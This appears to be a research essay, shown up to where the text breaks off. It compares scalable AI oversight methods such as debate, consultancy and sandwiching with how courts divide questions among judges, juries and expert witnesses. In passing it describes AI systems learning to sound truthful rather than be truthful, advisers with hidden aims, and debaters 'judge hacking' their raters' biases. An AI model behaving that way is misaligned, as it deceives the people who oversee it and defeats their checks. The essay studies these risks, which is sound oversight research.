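# Dividing oversight questions between lay judges and specialists

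## Who judges AI answers, and why courts are a useful comparison

An oversight question is one that someone must answer to accept, reject or reward what an AI system says or does. Examples include whether a contract summary leaves out a clause that matters, whether a program will run without deleting anything, and which of two replies about chest pain gives the better advice. Companies that build AI systems put many such questions to people who often know less about the subject than the system does. Courts have long faced a similar difficulty, since they ask citizens with no special training to settle disputes about surgery, bridges and patents. In both settings, someone has to work out which questions an ordinary person can decide, which need a specialist, and which become manageable only when broken into smaller ones.

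### Where human judgments enter

Most chatbots start as a large language model, a program that learns to continue text by training on an enormous amount of it. Developers then shape its behaviour with ratings. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people score or rank the model's outputs, and developers use those ratings to train a second program, the reward model, to predict how a person would rate outputs nobody has looked at. The reward model scores new outputs in bulk, and training pushes the chatbot towards whatever scores well. Each person's rating therefore slightly affects how the chatbot responds to everyone.

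Rating answers is one of several ways people judge AI systems. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem*, find human judgments at every stage: people select the training data, state preferences between outputs, audit finished systems and monitor them in use. In *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, human reviewers also confirm alarms from automatic filters before anyone takes a costly step. Developers have other AI models do some of the rating, which is cheaper, but somebody still has to decide whether those models rate well. Oversight today "bottoms out in human judgement", as Shi, Christ and colleagues wrote in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026).

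All of this depends on the rater being able to tell good answers from bad ones. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by how far people can do this. People can demonstrate some tasks, such as labelling a photograph, and the system can copy the demonstration. They cannot demonstrate others, such as a robot's backflip, but can recognise success when they see it. In still harder tasks, the answer has a flaw too subtle for people to find, so their ratings stop reflecting its quality. AISI gives the example of a model that writes code for judges who cannot tell by reading it whether it will run.

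The reward does not distinguish true answers from answers the rater believes are true, so training on it will teach models to sound truthful whether or not they are, as Michael, Mahdi and colleagues warned in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). This can happen without any intention to deceive. Irving and Askell (2019) point out in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* that such a system might have no notion of truth apart from the answers people rate highly. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) extends the worry to AI systems that do research, arguing that human approval does not indicate correctness on loosely defined tasks that are hard to supervise.

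Lack of expertise is only one of five bottlenecks in human supervision that Voudouris and colleagues identify. The others are biased judgment, contested values, limited attention, and difficulty reasoning about what would have happened otherwise. Sending a question to a specialist helps with the lack of expertise but does not remove the other four, because specialists also get tired and disagree about values.

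Shi and colleagues put 3,957 safety-related questions, such as whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe, to 416 people recruited online. The most common answer among three raters was right on 62.5% of the questions, and Anthropic's Sonnet model was right on 65.3%. The researchers had picked tasks on which models often fail, so we can't conclude much about AI in general from the similar scores. People and the model failed on different questions, and a human check is worthwhile for the 12.7% that people got right and the model got wrong. On the questions Sonnet got wrong, raters working alone were right 36.7% of the time, while raters who chose from a list of answers Sonnet had drafted were right 20.6% of the time. The comparison was observational, so the help may not account for the whole difference, but raters who rely on a system do seem to adopt some of its errors.

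### Lay judges, specialists and smaller questions

A lay judge is a person who decides a question without training in its subject, such as a juror or a non-expert rater. A car owner who hears two mechanics disagree about a gearbox and chooses one of them to fix it is acting as a lay judge. A specialist adjudicator is a person or body chosen to decide a question because of expertise in its subject. If the owner and the garage later have a dispute and agree to accept an independent engineer's finding, the engineer is a specialist adjudicator. The mechanics may know as much as the engineer, but they don't qualify because they have no power to decide the dispute. Both labels depend on the question as well as the person, so a heart surgeon judging a dispute about bridge bolts is a lay judge.

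Decomposition means replacing one hard question with smaller ones whose answers settle it. A diner who doubts a long restaurant bill can check that the table ordered each dish, that each price matches the menu and that the addition is correct. These checks take no skill, and if they cover every charge, a bill that passes them all is right. But if the diner forgets to ask about the service charge, the total can be wrong even when every smaller answer is true.

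### Scalable oversight, debate and consultancy

Scalable oversight methods are meant to help people supervise AI systems on tasks they could not evaluate unaided. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, ask that the supervision stay reliable even when a model knows things its overseers do not or is acting to mislead them. AISI describes the common strategy as reducing harder problems to easier ones that people can judge reliably. AI usually does the extra work. For example, a second model might look for errors in the first one's answer or argue the opposite case. The person is not expected to become an expert in the process.

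In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge picks one. Irving and colleagues, who proposed debate as a way to train AI, give the example of choosing where to go on holiday. One debater proposes Alaska and the other Bali. Bali sounds warmer, but the first debater points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, and the second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one side has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind. The judge considers only the line of argument that two well-matched opponents chose to contest, not everything that could be said about Alaska and Bali. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) describes versions in which the debaters keep narrowing the dispute and the human rules only on the final sub-problem. In training, the winner gets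 the reward, so the debaters learn only to win. The proposal therefore depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, which Irving and colleagues left to be tested by experiment.

In consultancy, a single AI adviser argues for an answer that may be wrong, with no opponent, and the judge questions the adviser before deciding. Michael and colleagues introduced this procedure as a baseline for debate to beat. They assigned the adviser the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always trusted it would do no better than chance. They meant consultancy as a worst case of RLHF, where one person also faces one unreliable expert, although an ordinary chatbot is not told to defend wrong answers half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) finds the same structure in everyday use, whenever a person decides whether to accept a single model's answer.

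In open consultancy, the adviser gives the answer it favours. Fabien Roger (2024), who named the procedure in *Open consultancy*, argued that it resembles ordinary RLHF more closely and is a stronger alternative to compare debate against. He reasoned that if training has made the adviser as convincing as it can be, and its best case for the right answer convinces the judge more than its best case for the wrong one, then the adviser scores best by choosing the right answer, even if it has hidden aims. If the case for the wrong answer is at least as convincing, the adviser can score just as well or better by choosing that answer. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) reported something similar to this second case in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. Their judges, which were AI models, found the adviser about equally convincing whether it had picked the right answer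 or the wrong one.

Sandwiching is a way to test such methods. In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, Ajeya Cotra (2021) proposed placing a model between two groups of people, one less capable than the model at some task and one more capable. The less capable group works with the model without help from the experts, who check at the end whether the group reached the answers they would have given. Cotra's example is whether people with no medical training can get sound health advice from a model that has absorbed both medical research and internet rumour. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies the idea to software, with a user who can describe the program they want but cannot review the code.

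Bowman and colleagues ran an early, simplified trial of sandwiching in which answer keys stood in for the experts. Participants answered 100 specialised exam questions, or 100 questions about a story too long to read in the five minutes they had, and could consult a chatbot. With its help they scored about 10 percentage points higher than the chatbot alone and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided. Only five people answered each set, and the researchers dropped one from each because that person, unaided, outscored the model and so did not fit the role of non-expert. Sandwiching also needs somebody who knows the answers, but researchers worry most about systems that no expert could check, so applying a success to those systems requires extrapolation. A reader who replied to Cotra's post was more pessimistic, writing that business owners who know no law have for centuries had to get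 contracts from lawyers who do not know the business, and that an owner who understood both would usually end up with a much better contract.

### What courts ask of judges, juries and experts

In a jury trial, a professional judge and a group of citizens decide different questions. The judge decides questions of law, including what the rules require and which evidence the jurors may hear. The jury decides questions of fact, such as who did what and what caused the damage. The judge tells the jurors what the law is, and they apply it to the facts as they find them. They usually return a single answer on who wins, though a court can ask them to answer several questions separately. In a trial without a jury, the judge does both jobs. Unlike most countries, the United States still uses juries widely in civil cases, which include lawsuits over injuries, patents and contracts.

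Some questions are about neither fact nor law. Irving and Askell mention medical malpractice as a matter that may require detailed knowledge of both medicine and law, but it also requires value judgments. Whether the surgeon cut the nerve is a question of fact, and how long the patient had to file the claim is a question of law. How much money the patient should get for the pain is largely a question of value, and so is part of what jurors decide when they ask whether the surgeon took reasonable care. A specialist can say a great deal about the nerve but has no special authority on how much the pain is worth.

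Oversight questions divide in much the same way. Whether a command will erase a user's files is a question of fact. Whether the developer's written policy lets the AI agent run it without asking is closer to a question of law, and whether people should accept the risk for the sake of speed is a question of value. Raters seldom receive these questions separately. Irving and Askell note that when people label statements as better or worse, their labels cover both plain facts ("rain falls from clouds") and judgments about what is good. Buhl and colleagues limit their plan for debate training to research questions and exclude value judgments.

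Courts get technical knowledge from expert witnesses. An ordinary witness reports what he or she saw or heard. An expert may also give an opinion, if the judge finds that the expert is qualified and used reliable methods. In American courts, each side normally picks and pays its own experts, so jurors often hear two qualified people contradict each other. The jurors, who usually lack the experts' training, must then decide whether to believe one of them or neither.

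### How far the comparison holds

In their original proposal for debate between AI systems, Irving and colleagues observed that legal argument includes experts who explain details to judges and juries with no knowledge of the field. They suggested that a better understanding of when legal argument reaches the truth would help in designing AI debates. In a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, Cullen O'Keefe compared debate with the law of evidence. American courts admit relevant evidence by default but make many exceptions, and O'Keefe noted that many of these exist because the people who decide the facts are fallible. A judge may exclude relevant evidence if the danger of misleading or prejudicing the jury substantially outweighs its value as proof. Other rules restrict second-hand statements and the use of a person's character to prove what that person did on one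 occasion. O'Keefe suggested that designers could learn from this experience which kinds of argument tend to mislead, and could train AI debaters to avoid them or have a mediator screen them out before the judge sees them.

The comparison is limited, partly because courts have aims other than truth. They have to end disputes, so a verdict usually stands even when doubts remain. They also need the public to accept the process as legitimate, and a jury of citizens can help with that even where some other body would be more accurate. By contrast, a developer who hires raters can discard their verdicts as soon as better evidence turns up.

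Courts also rarely learn the true answer, such as whether a drug really caused an illness, so it is hard to say how often juries get technical questions right. Experiments on AI oversight have the opposite problem. Researchers pick questions with known answers so that they can score the judges, but as Irving and Askell observe, the questions that call for debate are the ones with no other source of truth.

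AI debaters also differ from lawyers, who argue their client's side. Irving and colleagues proposed letting debaters choose which answer to defend, even if both choose the same one, so that neither has to lie. Most later experiments have assigned the sides, which makes them more like a courtroom than the original proposal.

The most important difference for safety is how much practice an advocate gets. A trial lawyer usually faces a given jury once. A developer can train an AI debater through thousands of rounds against the same judge, or against a reward model that imitates the judge, and the training will reinforce whatever that judge falls for. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "judge hacking" for an AI system exploiting a judge's biases. Lawyers play on jurors' biases too, and the rules of evidence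 restrain them. But those rules grew out of long experience with human advocates, so they may not cover an argument that persuades lay people but that no human advocate has ever tried.

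## Whether a layperson can judge between experts

In 1901 Learned Hand, an American lawyer who later became one of the country's most admired judges, argued that jurors have no rational way to choose between experts who contradict each other. Courts call experts because jurors lack specialised knowledge, but jurors would need that same knowledge to work out which expert is right. *Juries Judging Science* (Hans, 2025) quotes Hand's objection that jurors must judge between statements that each rest on "an experience confessedly foreign in kind to their own". Hand thought a jury in this position was as badly off as one with no experts.

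Suppose two toxicologists disagree about whether a certain dose of arsenic kills within an hour. Courts usually tell jurors to judge an expert's credibility as they would any other witness's, but Saks (2023) calls this "more of an illusion than a solution". Watching the toxicologists might expose a liar, but it won't help if both are sincere and one is mistaken. Saks adds that the judge, whose job includes keeping unsound testimony from the jury, has the same trouble recognising it.

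Before courts relied on witnesses hired by the two sides, they sometimes picked jurors who knew the trade in question or called in skilled people to advise the court. Hand considered the hired witnesses an anomaly. He proposed that a tribunal of neutral experts, rather than the jury, settle the disagreement and tell the jury what general truths applied to the case. In the poisoning example, the tribunal would say how fast arsenic kills at a given dose, and the jury would decide whether the defendant put it in the tea. This leaves jurors the facts they are able to judge. But whoever chooses the tribunal's members probably won't be an expert, and the members may disagree.

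### Brewer's coin toss

In 1998 the legal scholar Scott Brewer argued that a verdict is legitimate only if the people who reached it had good reason to believe the facts behind it, even if those facts turn out to be true. He called this requirement intellectual due process. A court that settled scientific disputes by tossing a coin would be right about half the time, but nobody would accept its verdicts. *No Need to Toss a Coin*, a later article on conflicting experts, discusses the same norm, under which a decision is not legally justified if the beliefs behind it are arbitrary.

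Brewer considered four ways a non-expert might choose between experts, including the following three. Jurors could try to assess the science directly, but they need experts because they cannot do that. They could look for obvious failures of reasoning, such as an expert contradicting herself, but few scientific errors are that obvious. They could judge by demeanour, but a calm and confident manner has no known connection with being right, and lawyers pay well for witnesses who have it.

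The remaining option is to defer to the expert with better credentials. But to know which credentials are worth having, jurors must trust other experts, whose standing they would also have to establish. Even then, the two witnesses may have equally good credentials. Brewer concluded that when sincere experts are about equally well credentialed, a lay judge will on average do no better than a coin toss. Opposing experts in lawsuits often have similar credentials, because each side has every reason to find a witness with an impressive CV.

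Brewer proposed giving scientific training to the person with legal authority to decide, but that person would still be a lay judge on most subjects. A judge with a chemistry degree has little advantage when two epidemiologists disagree about how to count cancer cases.

### Goldman's five sources of evidence

In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) gave a more hopeful answer. He was responding mainly to John Hardwig, who had held that a layperson's trust in an expert is necessarily blind. Goldman grants that a layperson usually lacks the expert's reasons for a conclusion, but the layperson may have other reasons to think one expert's case is better founded than the other's. Similarly, jurors did not see the crime, but they can find out whether an eyewitness was at the scene and has good eyesight. If laypeople can check experts in a comparable way, Hand was wrong to assume that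 choosing between them always takes knowledge of their subject.

Goldman lists five sources of evidence a layperson can use to judge between two experts: the arguments they exchange, agreement from other experts, other people's appraisals of the two, their interests and biases, and their track records.

When experts argue in front of a layperson, some of their statements are what Goldman calls exoteric, meaning an outsider can check them. Others are esoteric, meaning only specialists can tell whether they are true. If the exoteric statements settle the dispute, the layperson can accept the conclusion on its merits. They seldom do, because most of an expert's premises are esoteric, and an outsider also struggles to judge how strongly they support the conclusion. Goldman therefore describes an indirect route. If one expert rebuts every point the other makes, and the other leaves points unanswered,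 the layperson can infer that the first probably knows more and so is more likely to be right. But a layperson may not recognise an empty rebuttal. An experienced witness may answer instantly and wrongly while a better scientist hesitates. Goldman concedes that polish can mislead, and calls using this kind of evidence "a very delicate matter".

The value of agreement among other experts depends on how they came to agree. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. A thousand followers provide no more evidence than the guru alone, even if the guru is usually right. He proves this with Bayes' rule, in which the strength of evidence is how probable the evidence would be if a claim were true, divided by how probable it would be if the claim were false.

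To put invented numbers on it, suppose an expert calls a chemical dangerous in 80% of cases where it is dangerous and 20% of cases where it is not. Her verdict has a ratio of 4. It moves someone who started at 50% to 80%. If a second expert agrees with her, the listener multiplies the 4 by a further ratio:

P(second expert agrees, given that the first is right) ÷ P(second expert agrees, given that the first is wrong)

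If the second expert is just as reliable and worked separately, this ratio is also 4. The two verdicts together then have a ratio of 16, which brings the listener to 94%. If the second expert repeats whatever the first says, both probabilities are 1, the further ratio is 1, and the listener stays at 80%, no matter how many such followers there are. The listener also stays at 80% if the second expert agrees with the first only 40% of the time, as long as the rate is the same whether the first is right or wrong. Goldman calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector. A partly independent expert, who would endorse 90% of the first one's correct verdicts and 60% of the mistaken ones, brings the listener to 86%.

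A layperson therefore needs some reason to think that the second expert would have noticed the first one's mistake. The layperson has such a reason if the second expert ran a separate experiment or seriously searched for flaws in the first expert's argument. Goldman thinks scientists often give laypeople some reason of this kind because they criticise each other's work. He also warns that people in one field commonly take their views from the same third party.

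Coady, in *When experts disagree*, denies that non-independent agreement is always worthless and says that Goldman's proof relies on an illegitimate assumption. A hypothetical case supports Coady. If followers chose their guru from fifty rivals because the guru kept being right, the size of the following is some evidence that the guru is reliable. But a layperson would need to know how the followers chose, which can be as hard to find out as whether they are independent.

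Since 1993 the Supreme Court has told federal judges to examine whether an expert's methods are reliable. Cheng (2022) argues in *The Consensus Rule* that neither judges nor jurors are competent to do this, and that the law should instead have them ask what the relevant community of experts believes. A layperson can often find that out, but the answer won't settle a case if the community is split or hasn't studied the question. A consensus can also come from a few influential people whom everyone else follows.

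Goldman treats appraisals and credentials as another kind of agreement. A university or professional body certifies people who have mastered the methods it considers basic and accept what it considers the basic facts, so its certificate is only as reliable as its own knowledge. Goldman cites the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who argued that mental health professionals had plenty of credentials but very doubtful expertise. A patient would not have discovered this by looking up more certificates.

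Evidence of interests and biases is often easier to get. If only one of two experts stands to gain from a conclusion, a layperson with no further evidence should prefer the other. Goldman cites research by Friedberg and colleagues on published reports about new cancer drugs. When non-profit organisations funded the research, 38% of reports reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% when drug companies funded it. Some of the gap may exist because companies fund research on drugs they already expect to look good, but the gap is large enough to make a reader cautious. This evidence doesn't help a layperson choose when both experts take fees. A layperson also can't easily spot a bias that affects a whole discipline, such as a habit of overstating results to attract funding.

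Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of the five. A layperson cannot say today whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given date in 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to. The claim changes from esoteric to exoteric, meaning that laypeople can check it and see who was right. Similarly, a driver can tell that a mechanic's repair worked without understanding it. Such successes are rarely lucky guesses, because so many wrong answers were possible. Track records also end the regress that worried Brewer, because once people have verified a few experts by results, they can give some trust to others whom those experts trained or recommend.

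But Goldman says jurors have no opportunity to look up a witness's track record. There may also be little record to find, since a toxicologist who testifies that a chemical caused one man's cancer may never learn whether it did.

Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, accepts that criteria like Goldman's are useful guides to choosing an expert, but he argues that they don't defeat scepticism because applying them deeply enough takes real expertise. A layperson can easily see that two laboratories agree, for example, but it may take a specialist to notice that both used the same contaminated samples. Levy recommends that people stop trying to solve the problem and work on making trust in experts better placed.

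Goldman's examples refute Hand's argument as a general claim about laypeople. Someone whose mechanic has fixed the car five times has a good reason to believe that mechanic over a stranger. Trials are a harder setting, since the witnesses have similar credentials, both sides pay their witnesses, and the jurors see only what the lawyers show them. Brewer's comparison to a coin toss still seems too pessimistic if one witness disagrees with nearly everyone in a field whose members openly criticize each other's work, and the jury hears about it, but it is much closer to the truth when the field is divided.

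### Sorting the questions inside a dispute

So far the lay judge has only had to choose between two experts, but a verdict in a technical case usually depends on several questions that call for different kinds of competence. The lawsuits over Roundup, a weedkiller developed by Monsanto, are a good test. The plaintiffs allege that Roundup gave them non-Hodgkin's lymphoma, a cancer that starts in white blood cells, and that Monsanto knew of the risk and failed to warn them. Hans reports that experts contradicted each other about the cause, and that some juries found for the plaintiff and others for the company.

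| Kind of question | Example in a weedkiller case | What it takes to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fact | How often did the plaintiff spray, and for how many years? | Everyday judgment of witnesses and records |
| Consistency between documents | Do the company's internal messages match what it told customers? | Careful reading, sometimes with a glossary |
| Honesty and motive | Did managers hide a danger they believed in? | Experience of how people behave |
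| Soundness of method | Did a study compare patients with suitable healthy people? | Training in how such studies go wrong |
| Statistical inference | Would this plaintiff probably have become ill anyway? | Training in statistics, and good data |
| Acceptable risk or reasonable conduct | Should a careful company have printed a warning? | A value judgment, made with the facts in hand |

A lay judge can decide whether managers buried a worrying study without being able to judge its quality. Managers who deny a danger they believe exists are lying, even if they are wrong about the danger. A company might also behave honestly and carefully while selling something that turns out to cause cancer.

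In 2019 the judge in one Roundup trial separated Monsanto's conduct from the question of whether glyphosate, the weedkiller's active ingredient, causes cancer. According to the ruling, as quoted by Hans, the evidence showed that Monsanto's approach to safety was "indeed reprehensible", though there was also mitigating evidence. The jury had found that Roundup more likely than not caused the plaintiff's cancer. But on whether glyphosate causes the disease, the judge wrote that "the metaphorical jury is still out" and that both sides of the scientific debate had credible evidence. The verdict and the judge's remark are compatible because a civil jury has to decide which side is more likely right, while scientists can wait for more studies.

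However, people find it hard to separate conduct from causation. Hans describes an experiment by Mark Alicke in which participants read about a speeding driver who caused an accident. Some read that he was hurrying home to hide an anniversary present for his parents, and others that he was hurrying to hide cocaine. Participants considered the driver with the cocaine more culpable, although the accident was identical. Similarly, jurors who have just read a company's callous emails may be more willing to believe that its product caused the disease. Callousness is not evidence of what a chemical does in the body, though the emails are relevant to causation if they describe test results.

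Hand's argument applies most directly to questions about method and statistics. Roundup juries heard about rodent experiments, studies comparing the past exposures of people with and without the cancer, and analyses that pooled earlier research. Hans cites survey results in which 60% of American adults could identify the value of a control group, so a jury will probably include several people who could not. Jurors could easily understand that Monsanto had sponsored some of the pooled research. That would justify caution about its conclusions, but they could not tell from the sponsorship whether anyone had miscounted the tumours.

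It is hard to tell whether a particular person would have become ill anyway. Suppose that a disease affects 10 in every 10,000 people who never use a weedkiller and 14 in every 10,000 who do. If the comparison is fair, the weedkiller causes 4 of those 14 cases. It is dangerous, but any one user with the disease would probably have had it without the weedkiller. If the figure for users were 25, the weedkiller would cause 15 of the 25 cases, and the same reasoning would favour the plaintiff. Jurors can follow this arithmetic once somebody explains it, but they cannot easily judge whether the figures apply to the plaintiff or whether the comparison was fair, since users may also be older or handle other chemicals.

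The divisions in the table overlap somewhat. A lay reader can find a possible flaw in a study's method just by comparing documents, for example by noticing that the summary mentions 500 patients and the results only 430, although it may take a specialist to say whether the missing 70 matter. The value judgment also depends on the science. Jurors are as entitled as anyone to say how large a risk deserves a warning, but they may give the wrong answer if they misjudge how large the risk was.

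### When both experts are copies of one AI model

In a debate between AI systems, the two debaters may be copies of one model, with the same training and knowledge. A judge then can't use some of Goldman's sources to choose between them. Both copies have the same credentials, such as exam scores, and the same general track record, so Brewer's condition of equally credentialed experts holds exactly. Credentials and track record can still help someone decide whether the model is worth consulting at all. Interests don't distinguish the debaters either if each gets the same reward for winning. A bias from their shared training will affect both, much like the discipline-wide bias that worried Goldman, and perhaps neither will mention it.

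Agreement between copies of a model is only weak evidence that their answer is correct. Chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, so if a model gives the same answer nine times out of ten, the answer is less likely to be a random slip. But if the model picked up a false belief in training, most of the copies will repeat it. In Goldman's terms, a second copy is less likely to agree with a slip than with a correct answer, but about as likely to agree with a learned mistake. Agreement among a guru's followers might count as evidence if they chose the guru for accuracy, but copies did not choose their model. Models from different companies are probably more independent, though they learn from much of the same text. Disagreement between copies can also be weak evidence. Sincere disagreement between two human specialists suggests that a question is open, but two copies will disagree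 even about a settled question if a developer assigns them opposite sides.

When the debaters are copies of the same AI model, their arguments remain the most usable evidence for a lay judge. If one copy quotes a sentence from a contract, the judge can open the contract and check. A better performance can't show that one copy knows more, because both know the same things, so it must come from chance or from the position that the copy had to defend. This could make the result more informative than a contest between people, in which a brilliant advocate can win with a bad case. But the result is evidence of the truth only if true positions are easier to defend, which the proposal for AI debate assumes. When the false answer is intuitive and the true one takes an hour to explain, the false answer may have the advantage in a debate between equally skilled debaters.

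A developer can also keep a track record for the whole procedure by showing lay judges several hundred debates on questions with known answers and counting how often they pick the right side on each kind of question. No juror can test a pair of expert witnesses this way. As with sandwiching, though, relying on the record for questions without known answers requires extrapolation. Success in debates about whether a program will crash is only a weak reason to trust lay judges on whether a weedkiller causes cancer.

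## How juries perform on technical evidence

Hand and Brewer argued from what jurors do not know, but how well juries perform is partly an empirical question, which researchers have studied since the 1950s. Because courts rarely learn the right answer, researchers have asked judges how they would have decided the same cases, watched juries deliberate, rated verdicts, and staged mock trials in which they control which expert has the better evidence. *Jury Decision Making* (Devine, Clayton and colleagues, 2001) reviewed 206 studies of deliberating juries from 1955 to 1999. Of these, 136 used mock juries, and only 13 were field studies or field experiments with real juries. Results from real trials have mostly been reassuring, while those from mock trials have been more worrying.

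### Agreement with the judge

In the 1950s Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel, of the University of Chicago, asked trial judges to record how they would have decided the jury trials they presided over. Judge and jury agreed in 78% of 3,576 criminal trials, and reportedly in the same share of civil trials. In 19% of the criminal trials the jury acquitted someone the judge would have convicted, and in 3% the reverse happened. In civil trials the disagreements favoured neither side. Kalven and Zeisel concluded that jurors generally understood the evidence but wanted stronger proof than judges did to convict.

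If confusion caused the disagreements, judge and jury should disagree more often in complicated cases. Kalven and Zeisel found about as much disagreement in easy cases as in difficult ones. Larry Heuer and Steven Penrod tested this again in a field study of 75 civil and 85 criminal trials, published in 1994. They looked separately at the complexity of the evidence, the complexity of the law and the quantity of information, and found that none of the three was significantly related to whether judge and jury agreed.

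*Judge-Jury Agreement in Criminal Cases* (Eisenberg, Hannaford-Agor and colleagues, 2005) partly repeated the original research with 318 trials for serious crimes in Los Angeles, the Phoenix area, the Bronx and Washington, DC. Judges and juries agreed in 75% of trials overall, ranging from 64% in Washington to 89% in the Phoenix area. Judges and jurors both rated the complexity of the evidence on a seven-point scale.

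| Complexity of the evidence | Agreement, using the judge's rating | Agreement, using the jurors' rating |
|---|---|---|
| Low (1 or 2) | 76% of 172 trials | 84% of 45 trials |
| Medium (3 to 5) | 81% of 104 trials | 75% of 214 trials |
| High (6 or 7) | 54% of 13 trials | 81% of 16 trials |

The 54% agreement rate is the only sign of a problem, and it comes from 7 agreements in 13 trials, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 25% to 80%. Agreement doesn't fall in the same way when complexity is measured by the jurors' own ratings. The bigger limitation is that judges considered fewer than 5% of these trials highly complex. We can't learn much from trials for robbery or drug sales about how a jury copes with weeks of testimony on cancer statistics.

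A jury that agrees with the judge can still be wrong. Both hear the same witnesses, so a plausible but mistaken expert may mislead them both, and few American judges have scientific training. As Goldman argues about a guru's followers, a second opinion adds little if the second person would probably make the same mistake as the first.

Some agreement would occur even if nobody had listened to the evidence. Leaving out juries that failed to reach a verdict, the judges in Kalven and Zeisel's criminal trials would have convicted in 83.5% of cases, and the juries did convict in 67.9%. Spencer (2006), in *Estimating the Accuracy of Jury Verdicts*, calculated how often they would have agreed if each had handed out verdicts at random in those proportions:

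0.835 × 0.679 + 0.165 × 0.321 ≈ 0.62

The actual rate, calculated the same way, was 80%. In the newer trials it was 77%, and chance alone would again have produced 62%.

Spencer then worked out what an agreement rate implies about accuracy. Suppose that the judge and the jury each reach the correct verdict with probability p, and that their mistakes are independent. Since there are only two possible verdicts, they agree whenever both are right or both are wrong:

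agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

If judges and juries agree in 77% of cases, the equation gives an accuracy, p, of about 87%, so the jury gets roughly one verdict in eight wrong. The equation also has a solution at 13%, where judges and juries are usually both wrong, and only outside knowledge rules that out. Spencer treats 87% as a likely upper limit on jury accuracy in these trials, because shared mistakes raise agreement without raising accuracy and judges are probably at least as accurate as juries on average. The estimate includes errors of every kind, including those caused by false testimony or missing evidence, so it doesn't separately measure how well jurors understood the experts.

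### Juries at work on expert testimony

Shari Seidman Diamond and her colleagues filmed jury deliberations in fifty civil trials in Arizona, where jurors may submit written questions to witnesses. The jurors asked experts 257 questions. A third were about causation, and others were about how the expert had reached a conclusion. Only 5.8% were about credentials or experience, which jurors would probably have asked about often if they had been choosing between experts by reputation.

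In the deliberations, the jurors discussed the experts' credentials but also tried to work out whether the experts were right. Those who seemed to understand the evidence best helped the others and tended to have the most influence. *Citizen Comprehension of Difficult Issues* (Cecil, Hans and Wiggins, 1991) found the same in case studies of civil juries, where jurors varied in competence and the more knowledgeable ones guided the rest.

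This is good evidence that jurors try to engage with the substance, but weaker evidence that they succeed. Jurors asked experts only about five questions per trial, and a juror who is lost may not be able to think of one. A single well-informed juror also has limited influence. According to Devine and colleagues, Kalven and Zeisel interviewed jurors from 225 trials and found that the majority on the first ballot prevailed more than 90% of the time. Majorities may often win because they are right, but a juror who alone understands the statistics probably has to persuade others before that first vote.

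Richard Lempert, a legal sociologist, reviewed thirteen long or technically difficult jury trials that scholars or journalists had already studied closely. They included disputes over trade secrets, polluted groundwater, asbestos, junk bonds and competition between companies. He rated the defensibility of eleven verdicts as high or moderate and of two as low. In the trade secrets case, the jurors seemed mystified by the chemistry, but Lempert thought nearly all of them favoured sensible outcomes because a fair decision did not require a scientist's understanding. This supports the idea that a lay judge can sometimes settle a technical dispute by answering the non-technical questions it raises.

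Hans reports that Lempert put much of the blame for the two weak verdicts on people other than the jurors. In the asbestos case, an expert for the plaintiffs testified that asbestosis, a lung disease, gets worse over time. Some plaintiffs were much less ill than others, but the defence called nobody to explain that the disease varies from person to person. The jury awarded damages as if every plaintiff would become as ill as the worst-affected one. In the groundwater case, a confusing verdict form led the jury to give inconsistent answers.

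Thirteen trials are too few to estimate an error rate, especially since scholars and journalists don't choose cases at random. "Defensible" is also a lower standard than "correct". But the asbestos case shows how a lay judge can fail in an adversarial procedure. The jurors had no way to correct a mistaken impression that neither side had challenged. A lay judge of an AI debate would be in the same position if a debater overlooked the weak point in its opponent's case.

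### When jurors cannot follow the science

Mock trials let researchers change one thing at a time. In *Complex Scientific Testimony*, Cooper, Bennett and Sukel (1996) showed 54 people each one of four versions of a filmed trial in which a worker blamed his cancer on PCBs, a group of industrial chemicals. The worker's expert was a professor with either a very impressive record or a more modest one, and he testified in either simple or technical language. In the simple testimony he said that PCBs had caused liver disease and immune system damage in animals, and in the technical testimony he spoke of "hepatomegaly, hepatomegalocytosis and lymphoid atrophy". Four graduate students in molecular biology judged that the simple and technical testimony conveyed the same information.

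Mock jurors found the expert more persuasive with better credentials when his language was technical, but credentials made little difference when it was simple. Relying on credentials is reasonable if you can't follow the argument, and Goldman lists them among a layperson's legitimate sources of evidence. The worry is that wording alone changed how much credentials counted, since the underlying science was the same in both versions.

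The experiment had only 12 to 16 people in each condition. Nobody cross-examined the experts, and the participants gave their verdicts without deliberating. Diamond's Arizona jurors heard cross-examination, deliberated, and could ask for explanations, which may be why they asked so little about credentials.

Jurors' own opinions can also affect how they judge research. In an early experiment that Hans describes, people read two studies of whether the death penalty deters crime, one that found a deterrent effect and one that didn't. Supporters of the death penalty found the first study more convincing, and opponents the second. After reading both, the two groups were further apart in their views. Law students and state judges also rated research on the death penalty more highly when its results matched their views, so legal training doesn't seem to remove this bias.

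### Noticing a flaw and acting on it

Courts rely on opposing experts and cross-examination to expose bad science. Lora Levett and Margaret Bull Kovera tested the use of opposing experts in 2008. They asked community members to read a summary of a case in which the defence's expert gave either high-quality or low-quality evidence. Some also received testimony from an opposing expert, which made them more sceptical of the defence's expert whether the evidence was good or bad.

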